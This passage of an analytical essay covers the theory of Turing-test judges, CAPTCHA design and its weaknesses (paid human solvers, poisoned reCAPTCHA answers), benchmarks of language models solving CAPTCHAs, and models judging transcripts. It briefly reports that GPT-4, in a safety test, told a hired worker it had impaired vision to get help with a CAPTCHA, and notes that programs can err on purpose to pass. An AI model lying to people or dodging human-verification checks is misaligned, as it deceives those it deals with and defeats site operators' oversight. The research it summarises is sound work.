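| Not computable | Computable | All that always answer | Some tester catches every machine |
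| Computable | Computable | Limited time per answer | Some tester catches every machine |
| Computable | Computable | Limited memory | Some tester catches every machine |

### When a program can copy the human

Suppose a program *M*_H answers every series of questions exactly as *H* does. Then *M*_H ▷ ⟨*J*, *H*⟩ for every judge *J*. Both witnesses give identical answers, so swapping them changes nothing the judge can observe, and the total variation distance is zero. The judge must announce the same side in both arrangements or never announce one, so it can't be right in both.

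If the judge is computable too, the machine doesn't have to read the questions. It can simulate beforehand a test in which copies of *H* play both contestants, record the answers, and repeat them in the real test. The real judge then receives the same pairs of answers as the simulated one, so it asks the same questions and the recorded answers fit them. Chutchev uses the term "generator" for a machine that always answers but ignores the questions.

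Such a generator always exists, but no single algorithm can produce it from the descriptions of *J* and *H* in every case. Suppose one could. Let each program in the numbered list play the human in turn, with a judge that asks only blank questions until the two witnesses' answers differ. The judge then computes what its human should have said and picks the witness who said it. For each of these pairs of judge and human, the algorithm supplies a generator that passes. Now form the diagonal series of answers, which differs from generator *n* at answer *n*. A program can produce this series, so it is on the list of humans, say as number *m*. Generator *m* is supposed to pass against this human, but it gives a different answer to question *m*, and the judge catches it.

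The practical obstacle is that a generator must always answer, but if the simulated conversation stalls, there is no general way to tell whether the next answer is late or will never come. If the judge and the human are known never to stall, the generator is straightforward to write. Chutchev also considers a stricter test in which a machine fails whenever it falls silent, even if the human is silent too. For that test, no algorithm can turn descriptions of the judge and the human into a passing machine of any kind.

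### When the human can do what the machine cannot

A computable judge can catch every machine if its partner has abilities that no program has. Chutchev imagines a human who can solve the halting problem. The human answers question *n* with the number of steps program *n* takes when run on its own description, or with 0 if the program never stops.

The judge can't solve the halting problem, but it doesn't have to. As long as the two answers agree, it carries on. When they differ, at least one of them is a number other than 0, and the judge runs program *n* for that many steps. If the program stops exactly then, the witness who gave the number is the human, and if not, it is the other one. A machine whose answers never differed from the human's would itself be solving the halting problem, which is impossible, so every machine sooner or later gives itself away. (Chutchev's printed rule has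 the judge act only when a number fails the check. A machine that always answered 0 would then escape, and the judge must also act when a number proves correct.)

Chutchev took the idea from Turing's discussion of the "mathematical objection" to thinking machines, which is that there are problems no machine can solve. Turing replied that there may be problems people can't solve either. Nobody has shown that people can solve the halting problem, and Chutchev doesn't claim that they can. He sets aside the question of how a person could simulate such abilities.

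The judge can also be the one with the special ability to know which programs stop, provided the machines always answer. It uses this ability to choose, one after another, programs that are certain to reply to the questions asked so far. It sends each program's description as a question, and the human, who needs no special powers, runs that program and gives a different answer. Eventually the judge reaches the program of the machine being tested, and the human's answer differs from the machine's. A copy of this human would escape detection, but it isn't in the class of machines being tested, because it would get stuck on questions that the judge avoids.

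The results for limited machines don't require the human or the judge to have impossible abilities. Suppose each machine has a maximum number of steps per answer, which the judge needn't know. The human works through a list that pairs every program with every possible time limit, stopping any program that exceeds its limit. At question *n*, the human runs item *n* on the list and gives an answer that differs from its *n*th answer. Every time-limited machine is somewhere on the list, so its answers differ from the human's by the time the human reaches that item. The judge can do the same calculation and see which witness gave the prescribed answer.

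Both partners are computable here, so some program could copy the human and pass, but that program isn't in the class because the human's calculations have no fixed time limit. The argument is similar for machines with a fixed limit on memory and program size, except that there are only finitely many of them and the number of questions the judge could need is known beforehand. The human again needs more resources than the machines have.

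This test is unworkable in practice because a program with a 1,000-bit description can be as far down a list as number 2^1000, or about 10^301, and the judge might have to ask that many questions. The test also, oddly, requires a person to do more computation than a computer can. A usable test would need tasks that are hard for machines and easy for people, which CAPTCHA's designers looked for.

An appendix gives the human a simpler advantage, a coin. The human answers at random, and the judge looks for a program that reproduces one witness's answers. To guard against coincidence, the judge counts program *k* only if it matches at least *m* + *k* − 1 answers, where *m* is a number that the judge's designer chooses. If the likelier of the two answers has probability *p*, the chance of a random series matching program *k* is at most *p*^(*m*+*k*−1). Adding this up over all programs gives at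 most *p*^*m*/(1 − *p*), so any given machine that always answers fails with probability at least

1 − *p*^*m*/(1 − *p*).

With a fair coin and *m* = 11, this is about 99.9%. But the result holds only if the machine has no physical source of random numbers. With one, it would produce answers just like the human's, and the judge could not tell the two apart.

### Two different humans

A computable judge can succeed in Chutchev's model but not in Sato and Ikegami's because Chutchev's human follows a procedure chosen to expose machines and is tested alongside the machine. In Sato and Ikegami's model, the human could be anybody, has no instructions and is alone with the judge.

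In the one-witness test, the judge must accept a human after some finite conversation. A program can store that conversation and pass by reciting the human's answers, even if the human has non-computable abilities. When the human is present as a second witness, the judge can delay its verdict and keep asking questions. A machine that has memorised the human's first thousand answers can match them for a thousand questions but may be wrong on the next. Only a machine that can match the human's answers indefinitely is sure to avoid detection, and no such machine exists if the human isn't computable.

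Real tests end after a few minutes, and for any finite conversation, some program can reproduce the human's side. The practical questions are therefore whether the machine being tested can produce such answers in time and whether its designer knows what the judge is looking for, rather than whether people are computable.

### A judge whose rule everyone knows

Flores García's machine wins because it has access to the judge's program. We can calculate the effect of such access in the earlier yes-or-no example, where humans say "yes" 80% of the time and the judge picks whichever witness says "yes", tossing a coin if the answers match. That judge was right 65% of the time against a machine that says "yes" half the time.

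Now the designer learns the rule and makes the machine always say "yes". Eight times in ten the human says "yes" too, and the judge tosses a coin. The other two times the human says "no", and the judge wrongly picks the machine as the human. The judge's accuracy is 0.8 · ½ + 0.2 · 0, or 40%.

A machine that always says "yes" isn't a perfect imitation of a human, since humans say "no" one time in five. Yet this judge is right less often against that machine than against a perfect imitation, where it would be right 50% of the time. The judge could do better, because only the human ever says "no". A judge who picked the witness who said "no", and guessed when both said "yes", would be right 60% of the time.

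More generally, if the machine says "yes" with probability *q*, the judge who picks "yes" is right with probability 0.9 − 0.5*q*, and the judge who picks "no" is right in the remaining cases.

| Machine says "yes" | Judge picks "yes" | Judge picks "no" | Secret coin chooses the rule | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| 50% | 65% | 35% | 50% | 65% |
| 80% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
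| 100% | 40% | 60% | 50% | 60% |

Switching permanently to "no" doesn't solve the problem, because the designer responds with a machine that always says "no", and the judge's accuracy falls to 10%.

### Secrecy, randomness and adaptation

If the judge tosses a coin before each game to choose between the two rules, its accuracy is 50% whatever the machine does. This holds even if the machine's designer knows about the coin, as long as the machine can't see how it lands. The coin toss stops the machine from pushing the judge's accuracy below 50%, but the judge gives up the 65% that a good fixed rule would get against a machine that says "yes" half the time. No judge can guarantee more than 50% here, because the machine can match the human by saying "yes" 80% of the time.

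A judge can guarantee more than 50% accuracy when the machine can't copy people perfectly. Suppose there is one witness, and the machine can adopt any of a range of answering habits or mix them at random. Let *d* be the total variation distance between human answers and the closest imitation available to the machine. By the minimax theorem of game theory, a judge who randomises in the right way can guarantee an accuracy of ½ + ½ · *d*. No judge can guarantee more, because the machine can use the closest imitation, and even a judge who knows this can't then exceed that accuracy.

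Randomness is more useful in the choice of questions. Imagine 100 questions that every human answers correctly, and a machine that can store the answers to 50 of them and gets the rest wrong. If the judge always asks the same question, the designer will store that answer, and the judge's accuracy is 50%. If the judge draws a question at random, the machine answers wrongly half the time, and accuracy rises to 75%. A judge who found out which answers were missing could ask one of those questions and be right every time, until the designer replaced the stored answers. All three figures equal the limit for the questions asked, so the gains come from asking questions that separate the witnesses better.

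*Variations of the Turing Test in the Age of Internet* (Neumann, Reichenberger and Ziegler, 2009) proves that one of its variants of the test is undecidable for a deterministic judge. It also gives an example of the use of randomness in online role-playing games. Some players used bots that repeated a fixed series of moves to kill the same monster and collect its coins. The operators stopped these bots by making the monster reappear in unpredictable places. This did not stop people in low-wage countries, who then did the repetitive work by hand and sold the proceeds.

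Coin tosses also weaken the theorem about perfect judges without overturning it. If the judge tosses *r* coins during a conversation, a machine can still prepare a recital for one particular sequence of results and hope that it comes up. The probability is 1/2^*r*, or about one in a million for 20 tosses, so enough tosses can make this kind of recital, on its own, very unlikely to fool the judge.

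To adapt, the judge must find out which verdicts were wrong. A judge who picks "yes" and keeps losing to a machine that always says "yes" can switch to "no" and reach 60%, if the machine stays the same. If the designer can predict the switch, the adaptive judge is a more complicated fixed judge, and the machine can change its answers at the same moment.

Each verdict reveals something about the judge's rule, so the rule becomes less secret with use. Against the judge who picks "yes", a machine that always says "yes" wins 60% of its games and one that always says "no" wins 10%. A designer who could try each machine a dozen times would usually learn the rule. If the judge tosses a coin for every game, both machines win half their games and the designer learns nothing about how the next toss will land.

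## CAPTCHA: a program as judge on the open internet

A CAPTCHA is a puzzle, such as a distorted word to type or a grid of pictures to click, that a website shows visitors before letting them open an account or post a comment. The name stands for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart". The judge is a program designed to work even against an opponent who has read its code.

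### One witness at a time

Turing's judge compares two witnesses, knowing that exactly one is human. A CAPTCHA examines each visitor alone and has to accept or reject them immediately. Because it has no second candidate for comparison, it needs a pass mark, and it can err by letting a machine in or by shutting a person out.

A CAPTCHA has no information about how many of its visitors are machines. Suppose people pass 96% of the time and a program passes 5% of the time. If both make the same number of attempts, about 95% of the successful attempts come from people. If the program makes 20 attempts for every human one, more than half of the successful attempts come from the program, even though the pass rates haven't changed.

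Vint Cerf, who helped design the internet's basic protocols, described this reversal of roles in a column for Communications of the ACM. In what he called "Turing Test 2", a program judges a human and another computer by exchanging text with them, and passes if it can tell which is which. Cerf counted CAPTCHA as a form of this test because a program has to separate people from programs by their replies. In theory, the person can read the distorted word and the machine can't. CAPTCHA fits the description only loosely, since it never has the two side by side. Cerf thought the general problem was hard because human and machine input arrives by the same paths, and serious because a program that can't tell them apart may hand out millions of fake email accounts.

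### From Naor's proposal to a definition

In 1996, the computer scientist Moni Naor proposed in *Verification of a human in the loop* that a web service, before processing a request, should set the sender a problem that people find easy but the best known programs fail a fair share of the time. Yampolskiy (2012), in *AI-Complete CAPTCHAs as Zero Knowledge Proofs*, lists Naor's requirements for these problems. A program should be able to produce many of them along with their solutions, and people should be able to answer quickly with a click or a few characters. Programs should often fail even with full details of how the problems are made. Each problem should also be short and take up little of the screen. According to ramimac.me's *A History of Human Interaction Proofs* (2023), Naor's examples included clicking on an animal's eye in a picture and saying what "it" means in "The dog killed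 the cat. It was taken to the morgue."

Naor's manuscript did not formally define such a test, but *CAPTCHA*, a 2003 paper by von Ahn, Blum and colleagues, did. As an example of why websites needed one, the paper describes a poll on the best graduate school in computer science that Slashdot ran in November 1999. Students at Carnegie Mellon and MIT wrote programs to vote in it. MIT finished with 21,156 votes and Carnegie Mellon with 21,032, while no other school reached 1,000.

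The definition requires that at least a share α of people pass the test with probability greater than β, and that any program that passes with probability greater than η can be used to solve a hard AI problem. A problem is hard if no current program solves it with a stated accuracy in a stated time, and AI researchers agree that such a program would be difficult to find. In a (0.9, 0.95, 0.01)-CAPTCHA, for example, at least 90% of people pass more than 95% of the time, and no program can pass more than 1% of the time without solving a hard problem.

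The "public" in CAPTCHA means that anyone can read the judge's code, and only the random numbers it draws for each test are secret. Imagine a judge that has a secret book and asks whether a paragraph makes sense, taking some paragraphs from the book and generating the others by program. This test might well separate people from machines, but Von Ahn and colleagues, who proposed the example, don't count it as a CAPTCHA because anyone who got hold of the book could pass without any advance in AI.

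This claim is more modest than the theorems of the previous section, which covered all possible programs. A CAPTCHA assumes only that current programs can't pass it. Von Ahn and colleagues say that nobody can prove it will stop every future program, since on a mechanistic view the human brain is itself a program that passes.

### How to mark a task the judge can't do

Because the judge starts with the answer, it can mark responses to a question it couldn't answer itself. It picks a word, draws it, distorts the drawing at random and sends the picture. A program can easily distort a word, but in 2003 programs had difficulty reading the result. Shieber's verifier also started with the answer, since she had chosen the network she scrambled.

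For a test of this kind, the security argument is short. Passing it *is* solving the problem of reading distorted words, so a program that passes often enough is the solution. Another design in the 2003 paper needs a real proof. There the judge shows two pictures, the second of them distorted, and asks whether both come from the same original. Suppose a program is good at this. Someone who wants to identify a distorted picture can run the program on it together with every original in the collection, keep the originals that the program calls a match, and choose one of those at random. If the program passes the test with probability η and the collection holds *N* pictures, this finds the right original with probability at least

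η / (1 + 2*N*(1 − η)).

With 1,000 pictures, a program that passes the test 99.9% of the time yields a method that is right at least 33% of the time. A program that passes 90% of the time guarantees a method that is right only about 0.45% of the time, compared with 0.1% for a blind guess. So a program could defeat the test in practice even though the theorem guarantees only slightly better than guessing on the underlying problem.

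Von Ahn and colleagues call the arrangement "win-win" because either the CAPTCHA keeps programs out or somebody has solved a useful AI problem. They could already cite an example of the second outcome. Greg Mori and Jitendra Malik had written a program that passed Yahoo's distorted-word test about 80% of the time and claimed it as progress in text recognition generally.

Researchers failed to build a CAPTCHA out of conversation. The judge would have to generate sensible passages of text that programs couldn't handle, but programs that write well tend to be about as good at judging what makes sense. Logic puzzles raised similar difficulties. CAPTCHAs therefore relied on eyesight, without the free choice of topic that made an answer in Turing's game such good evidence.

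### Asking more than once

Repeating a test can in principle widen any gap between people and programs. If a program passes 10% of the time, it passes twice in a row 1% of the time. The number of puzzles needed depends on the size of the original gap. If people passed 95% of the time and programs 90%, and every attempt were independent, the judge would need roughly 290 puzzles to get both kinds of error down to 5%, which is more than any visitor would tolerate. Once programs do better than people, the judge could try rejecting whoever does too well, but a program can make mistakes on purpose, as Turing expected.

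Repeating the test also makes it harder for people who struggle with the puzzle. Someone who passes 80% of the time passes three in a row only 51% of the time. May (2005), in *Inaccessibility of CAPTCHA*, a note for the web standards body W3C, warned that picture tests are a major problem for people who are blind, have low vision or have a learning disability such as dyslexia. When a judge must choose between a person and a machine, a person who answers badly can still be picked if the machine answers worse, but a CAPTCHA tests each visitor alone, without that comparison.

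### The two words of reCAPTCHA

In 2007 some of the same researchers started reCAPTCHA, which used people's answers to transcribe old books and newspapers. Von Ahn, Maurer and colleagues describe the procedure in *reCAPTCHA* (*Science*, 2008).

1. Two text-recognition programs read a scanned page. If they disagree about a word, or it isn't in the dictionary, the system marks the word as suspicious.
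2. The system shows a visitor the suspicious word and a "control word" whose answer it already has. It distorts both and puts them in random order.
3. The visitor types both words, but the judge marks only the control word. If that one is right, the visitor gets in, and the other answer becomes a vote on the suspicious word.
4. More visitors see the suspicious word, each with a fresh distortion. A human answer counts as one vote and a recognition program's reading as half a vote. A reading needs 2.5 votes to win, so two people and one program are enough, or three people.
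5. If the first three people agree with one another but with neither program, the word becomes a control word for later visitors.
6. If six visitors ask for different words before any reading wins, the system discards the word as unreadable.

reCAPTCHA correctly transcribed 99.1% of 24,080 words from old *New York Times* articles, compared with 83.5% for a standard recognition program. About two thirds of the suspicious words needed only two human answers. People passed the test 96.1% of the time, and visitors from English-speaking countries did slightly better than the rest.

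Unlike the 2003 judge, which made its own questions and so had the right answers, reCAPTCHA includes scanned words whose answers nobody has in advance. At step 5, the witnesses' answers become the answer key for later witnesses.

### When respondents agree on a wrong answer

Von Ahn and colleagues considered whether someone could corrupt the answer key with deliberately wrong answers, and called this infeasible in a note to the paper. An attacker's first three answers for a word would count only if he also got three control words right. With more than 100,000 possible control words, someone guessing at random would manage that about once in 10^15 tries.

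That calculation only covers attackers who can't read. Respondents who read the control words as well as anyone else have their votes counted, and the system can't distinguish three people who are right from three who share a mistake. (They don't know which word is the control, so anyone who falsifies a word at random will often fail the test, which slows deliberate poisoning without ruling it out.)

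Suppose a share *q* of the counted answers give the same wrong reading, the rest are correct, and neither reading matches the output of either recognition program. The wrong reading becomes a control word with probability *q*³, and it wins the vote if it reaches three votes first.

| Share giving the same wrong answer | Becomes a control word | Wins the vote |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| 30% | 2.7% | 16% |
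| 50% | 12.5% | 50% |
| 80% | 51% | 94% |

At 10%, 0.1% of suspicious words would become bad control words. reCAPTCHA was processing over 4 million suspicious words a day, so that would be over 4,000 daily. For each bad control word, the program rejects visitors who read it correctly and admits those who repeat the mistake.

The scheme depends on people making different mistakes, so that their agreement is good evidence of the correct reading. Copies of one program would tend to misread the same faded word in the same way, even without communicating. The designers gave known programs only half a vote each, but a program that passes the control word gets a full vote because the system classifies it as human.

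### Scoring the browser instead of the answer

Google bought reCAPTCHA in 2009 and shut down the word test in 2018. By then reCAPTCHA had mostly stopped relying on puzzles. ramimac.me dates the change to 2013, when reCAPTCHA began to analyse visitors' behaviour and let some low-risk visitors pass by ticking a box. An invisible version came out in 2017, and one that gives the website a risk score in 2018.

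A judge of this kind uses cookies, browser details and the visitor's behavior on the site. In effect, it measures how closely a visit resembles earlier visits that it classed as human or harmless. The ceiling on accuracy applies to browser traces as it does to answers, but this resemblance may also have little to do with being human. A person who blocks cookies can look suspicious, and an AI agent working in its owner's everyday browser can present the owner's device and history.

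Other checks examine only the device. In 2021, Cloudflare, a company that protects websites, tried a method that asks for proof of a security key signed by a trusted manufacturer. This shows that the visitor has access to approved hardware, and nearly replaces the test with a credential. Some sites instead make the visitor's computer do a calculation. As ramimac.me points out, that doesn't test for a human, though it does make each request require more computation.

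Google doesn't publish the code of its scoring system, so by the 2003 definition it isn't a CAPTCHA. Secrecy makes it harder to build a machine that can pass, and harder for outsiders to find out how many people the system turns away.

### How models and people do now

CAPTCHA results go out of date quickly. In *Open CaptchaWorld* (2025), people solved 93.3% of puzzles drawn from 20 modern types, and every model tested was far behind, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Less than a year later, Liu, Luo and colleagues reported in *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (2026) that Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 solved every puzzle that asked them to select an animal. On a "bingo" puzzle, where the visitor swaps two pictures to complete a row, leading models succeeded 80–90% of the time. Liu and colleagues explain that such puzzles break down into small steps that a model can check as it goes. In the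 bingo puzzle, the model reads the grid, lists the possible swaps and clicks on two squares.

*HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on ten kinds of CAPTCHA on simulated web pages. Four of the models read distorted text without error, so the original CAPTCHA task no longer keeps such models out. The best model overall, Claude Opus 4.6, solved 90% of the puzzles when only the answer counted. Eight of the ten kinds also had a stricter version, in which the judge checked the record of clicks and drags for signs that the visitor had worked through the puzzle.

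| Model | Answer only | Answer and actions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.0% | 23.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.3% | 45.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.8% | 26.3% |
| Grok 4 | 51.0% | 11.3% |

Checking the actions catches models that would pass on their answers alone. How useful this is to a website depends on how many people fail the same checks, since some people drag a slider clumsily too. The models weren't built to pass these checks, and a designer who knew the rules could train a model to follow them.

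Liu and colleagues designed 27 new types of puzzle, such as counting holes, following a shape that is visible only when it moves, and dragging jigsaw pieces. People solved 98.8% of the puzzles, while the best model, GPT-5.2, solved 5.9%. They varied the amount of reasoning for only one model, and more reasoning hardly helped it.

Part of that large gap comes from how the puzzles were chosen. Liu and colleagues kept a type of puzzle only if Gemini 3 Flash solved fewer than 30% of a trial set and people solved more than 90%. A low machine score may also not be low enough, because programs can try repeatedly. Von Ahn and colleagues wrote in 2008 that a CAPTCHA counts as broken if a program passes even 5% of the time, and gave 1 in 10,000 as a typical limit. GPT-5.2 had already broken the new puzzles by that standard, unless the website restricts the number of attempts.

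Liu and colleagues argue that the cost would ruin an attacker. Their argument is reasonable for GPT-5.2. Its scores on the separate puzzle types imply that it solved eight of 135 puzzles, and the run cost $3,122, or about $390 per solved puzzle. But Gemini 3 Flash's scores imply that it solved 14 of 519 for $6.50 in total, or about 46 cents per solved puzzle. I doubt that this would ruin an attacker, who also has a much cheaper option.

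### The human who works for the machine

The cheaper option is to pay a person. Cerf described the practice in Communications of the ACM. A program forwards the puzzle to a human, who gets money or some other benefit for solving it, and then returns the answer to the judge as its own. Researchers at the University of California San Diego found in 2010 that a million solutions cost as little as $1,000, or a tenth of a cent each. At the reCAPTCHA paper's reported average of 13 seconds per puzzle, one worker could solve about 275 an hour, which at that price would sell for less than 28 cents before any middleman took a share.

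Turing's human witness tries to help the judge, while the paid solver earns money when the judge accepts his answer. He still does what a good human witness should, working carefully and giving the best answer he can. The judge correctly decides that a human solved the puzzle, but a program uses the answer to get the account.

The solver has no reason to withhold help, because he isn't competing with the machine to be the one judged human. He may not even know who he is working for. OpenAI reported in 2023 that, during a safety test, its model GPT-4 told a hired worker that it had impaired vision and needed help with a CAPTCHA.

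Shieber's six-line program fooled two judges by passing messages between them. Paid solving works in a similar way, with a program passing the CAPTCHA to a person who willingly solves it. Turing's isolation rule would forbid this, but a website can't isolate its visitors. The win-win argument doesn't apply here, because the CAPTCHA fails without anyone solving an AI problem. A puzzle that is harder for machines doesn't help as long as people can still solve it.

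CAPTCHAs still work as a kind of toll on programs. At the 2010 price, solving one for each of a billion requests would cost $1 million, while solving one to open a single email account would cost a tenth of a cent.

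## Language models judging from transcripts

CAPTCHA's designers never managed to build a test out of conversation. Language models can read a conversation and judge it, so researchers have begun giving them transcripts of finished conversations and asking which witness was human. A model used this way is a transcript judge. How well it does the job depends on whether the goal is to identify the human correctly or to agree with people, and the first person to propose a test of this kind wanted agreement.

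### Watt's inverted test

The cognitive scientist Stuart Watt put the machine in the judge's seat in *Naive psychology and the inverted Turing test* (1996). His condition for passing, which Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans*, quote in full, has three parts. The machine passes if it

1. can't distinguish between two humans,
2. can't distinguish between a human and a machine that passes the ordinary Turing test, and
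3. can distinguish between a human and a machine that human judges tell apart in the ordinary test.

By Watt's standard, a machine judge has to be right and wrong in the same cases as people, so a perfect judge wouldn't pass. Jones and Bergen's human judges picked GPT-4.5 with its persona prompt as the human over a real person in 73% of games, so a machine that reliably spotted GPT-4.5 would not be judging as people do.

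Watt chose this odd target because he was interested in the judge. He argued that the ordinary test depends on "naive psychology", an evolved faculty that people use to understand and predict one another. His doctoral thesis, *Seeing things as people* (Watt, 1998), describes it as a natural ability, present from childhood, to think about our own and other people's minds. He asks what makes people think a thing has a mind, and sets aside whether it really has one. In the ordinary test, the judge's naive psychology biases the verdict, but only the witness is scored. A machine with the same faculty should see minds where people see them, even where people are mistaken. Watt inverted the test to examine directly how a judge attributes minds.

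In a 1996 reply to Watt's article in the online journal Psycoloquy, the cognitive scientist Robert French argued that a mindless program could pass the test. His program relies on a survey in which many people answer questions that draw on associations they are barely aware of. One such question, from his earlier work, is how good a name "Flugblogs" would be for a breakfast cereal. The program stores the typical ratings, puts the same questions to a witness, and measures how far the witness's ratings are from the human ones. This is close to what the best possible judge does with known answer frequencies, and it requires only a survey and some arithmetic.

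French's program meets Watt's condition only if the machines that fool people also give humanlike ratings. That may not hold when the human judges mostly make small talk, as Jones and Bergen's did. The program could then identify a machine from its breakfast cereal rating even though the machine had fooled the people, and it would fail Watt's condition because it judged more accurately than they did.

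Selmer Bringsjord, a philosopher and computer scientist, stated his objection in the title of his reply, *The Inverted Turing Test is Provably Redundant*. One reason to suspect redundancy is that Turing's judge can ask anything, so he can show a witness two conversations and ask which one involved a machine. The ordinary test then includes the inverted one, but only if the judge thinks to ask, and it doesn't score that ability separately.

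### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as judges

In 2024, Rathi and colleagues tried the inverted test on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now obsolete. Each model read 500 transcripts one at a time and gave a verdict, a confidence level and a reason. The transcripts came from an earlier experiment by Jones and Bergen, in which each live judge questioned one witness. Half of the witnesses were people, and the others were ELIZA or GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with various prompts. In a parallel study, 109 students at San Diego each read 50 of the transcripts.

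| Judge | Accuracy | Real people judged human | Best GPT-4 witness judged human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live judges | 64.8% | not given | 50.9% |
| Student readers | 48.6% | 58.2% | 78% |
| GPT-4 | 36.4% | 34.8% | 70.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 31.4% | not given | not given |

The students and GPT-4 both judged the best GPT-4 witness human more often than they did real people. (The live judges' 50.9% is close to half because Rathi and colleagues chose transcripts on which those verdicts were evenly split.) Both models identified ELIZA as a machine every time, so they were not simply accepting every witness as human.

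GPT-4's accuracy of 36.4% is well below chance, so it picked up a real difference but misinterpreted it, as people did when judging GPT-4.5 with a persona. With its verdicts reversed, it would have been right 63.6% of the time, almost as often as the live judges. Rathi and colleagues suggest that a model trained to imitate human text may not represent that text precisely enough to distinguish it from imitations.

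The result is mixed in Watt's terms. Rathi and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between the students and the models. They report a p-value of 0.81, but their *z* of 1.75 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.08, so the evidence is weaker than reported. The students and GPT-4 also agreed on only 56% of verdicts, so they were often wrong about different witnesses.

In a further trial, GPT-4 judged 50 transcripts in sequence and could see its earlier verdicts, but was not told whether they were right. Its accuracy rose to 58%. Rathi and colleagues conclude that it had matched the students' 58.2%, but that figure is the share of real people the students recognised as human. The students' overall accuracy was 48.6%. With only 50 transcripts, GPT-4's true accuracy in this trial could be from about 44% to 71%.

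Two simple measurements did better than all of these readers. Both use a small language model to calculate how probable a piece of text is. The likelihood method, which relies on the tendency of machine writing to use probable words, classified 62% of the transcripts correctly. The curvature method measures how much the text's probability falls after small changes, and the fall tends to be larger for machine writing than for human writing. It was right 69% of the time, more often than the live judges. Both scores are somewhat inflated, because Rathi and colleagues set the dividing line between human and machine using the same transcripts they scored the methods on.

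### When the judge leans one way

The live judges in that study came from social media and the readers from a university, so their results might have differed because they were different groups of people, rather than because one group asked questions and the other only read transcripts. Rathi, Bergen and Jones repeated the comparison in 2025 in *Judging the Judges*, using students from a single pool in both roles. The live judges were right 64% of the time and the readers 60%, a gap that could easily be chance. GPT-4o read the same transcripts and was right 49% of the time.

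Live judges can follow up on a suspicious answer and see how long a witness takes to reply. These advantages helped them very little, perhaps because they didn't know which questions to ask, or because the questions people think of no longer expose a language model.

GPT-4o scored low partly because it was biased towards answering "human". It called 81% of the witnesses human, correctly identifying 92% of the people but only 25% of the machines. This bias lowered its score because 395 of the 616 witnesses were machines. Someone who always answered "machine" would have been right 64% of the time, as often as the live judges.

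Averaging each judge's accuracy on people and on machines removes the effect of this uneven mix. The live judges then score 65.5%, the readers 63% and GPT-4o 58.5%. GPT-4o still scores lowest, but the gap between it and the live judges shrinks from 15 points to 7.

The reasons GPT-4o gave help explain the bias. It cited informal tone and humour as signs of a human, and politeness and perfect grammar as signs of a machine, more often than the human judges did. One witness was prompted to write informally and make spelling and grammar mistakes. GPT-4o judged that witness human 95% of the time, compared with 84% for the human readers.

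Watt wanted a machine to show "the same regularities and anomalies" as people when it ascribes mental states. GPT-4o's agreement with the readers' consensus was 0.27, while the readers' agreement with one another was 0.54, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement. Rathi and colleagues point out that even 0.54 is moderate. If people disagree this much about who is human, it isn't clear whose verdicts the machine should match.

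### Inverse Turing Bench

A judge that must choose between two witnesses can't call both human. In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) built such a test from the five-minute games that Jones and Bergen ran for their three-party experiments. Dropping the shortest conversations left 557 pairs of transcripts. In each pair, the same live judge questions a person in one transcript and a machine in the other, and the machine judge must say which is which. The researchers prompted language models to ignore the questioner and look only at the witness.

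The table gives the best result for each of a selection of judges. The 95% intervals are calculated from the number of pairs.

| Judge | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPTZero, witness's words only | 89.41% | 87–92% |
| GPTZero, whole conversation | 86.18% | 83–89% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.92% | 74–81% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.94% | 72–79% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.22% | 64–72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.20% | 59–67% |
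| Human judges | 54.58% | 50–59% |
| GPT-4 | 48.29% | 44–52% |
| DetectGPT | 46.32% | 42–50% |
| GPT-3.5 | 39.86% | 36–44% |

GPTZero is a commercial program for detecting machine-written text. The human figure is apparently the live judges' score in these games, since Hager and colleagues don't mention any other people reading the transcripts. If so, several programs that only read the conversations did better than the people who had asked the questions.

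Taken at face value, GPTZero's accuracy implies a total variation distance of at least 2 × 0.894 − 1, or about 0.79, between the distributions of transcripts under the two possible arrangements of human and machine. The transcripts contained plenty of evidence to tell the witnesses apart, but the human judges missed or misread it.

GPT-3.5 still scores significantly below chance, as it did in 2024. Hager and colleagues observe that newer and larger models generally judge better, with clear exceptions. The benefit of longer reasoning is especially uneven. With the highest reasoning setting instead of no reasoning, Opus 4.6 got two more pairs right and Sonnet 4.6 got 27 fewer. GPT-5.4 got 21 more right on the high setting than on the low one.

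The forced choice also makes the task easier, because GPTZero can pick whichever witness has the higher "human" score even if both scores are low. When it had to label each conversation separately as human or machine, it was right 77.38% of the time. That figure is more relevant to a website or a reader with doubts about a single account, though it comes from a set in which half the witnesses were human.

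### Opposite blind spots

The overall scores don't show the large differences between kinds of machine witness. The machine had a persona prompt in 271 of the pairs and none in the other 286.

| Judge | No persona | Persona |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.80% | 59.04% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93.36% | 57.56% |
| Human judges | 68.53% | 39.85% |

The no-persona column includes 61 pairs with ELIZA, which both language models identified every time. Without those pairs, Opus 4.6's accuracy falls only to 94.7%, so they don't explain why adding a page of persona instructions reduces it to little better than guessing.

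The instructions tell the model to play a 19-year-old who likes video games, keep most replies under five words, never end a sentence with a full stop, leave apostrophes out of contractions, and occasionally use slang such as "fr" and "ngl". A judge that looks for a plausible, casual person will therefore mistake the model for one.

Hager and colleagues print one sample pair without saying which witness is human. One witness likes hiking and the beach, and orders a cheeseburger without tomato. The other plays *League* and *Overwatch* and writes both "fr" and "ngl". Anyone who has seen the persona prompt will suspect that the gamer is the machine. But the gamer also types "haven't" and "what's" with apostrophes, which the prompt forbids, so he may be a real student who writes that way.

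GPTZero's accuracy stayed about the same with the persona. Hager and colleagues describe it as a statistical detector, which examines how probable the words are rather than whether a person would plausibly say them. Telling a model to be terse and chilled evidently leaves the patterns GPTZero detects. But its accuracy fell to 59.02% on ELIZA, which most people would find the easiest machine to spot. ELIZA's rule-based text doesn't resemble the language-model output GPTZero was trained on. Hager and colleagues conclude that GPTZero is more a language-model detector than an AI detector.

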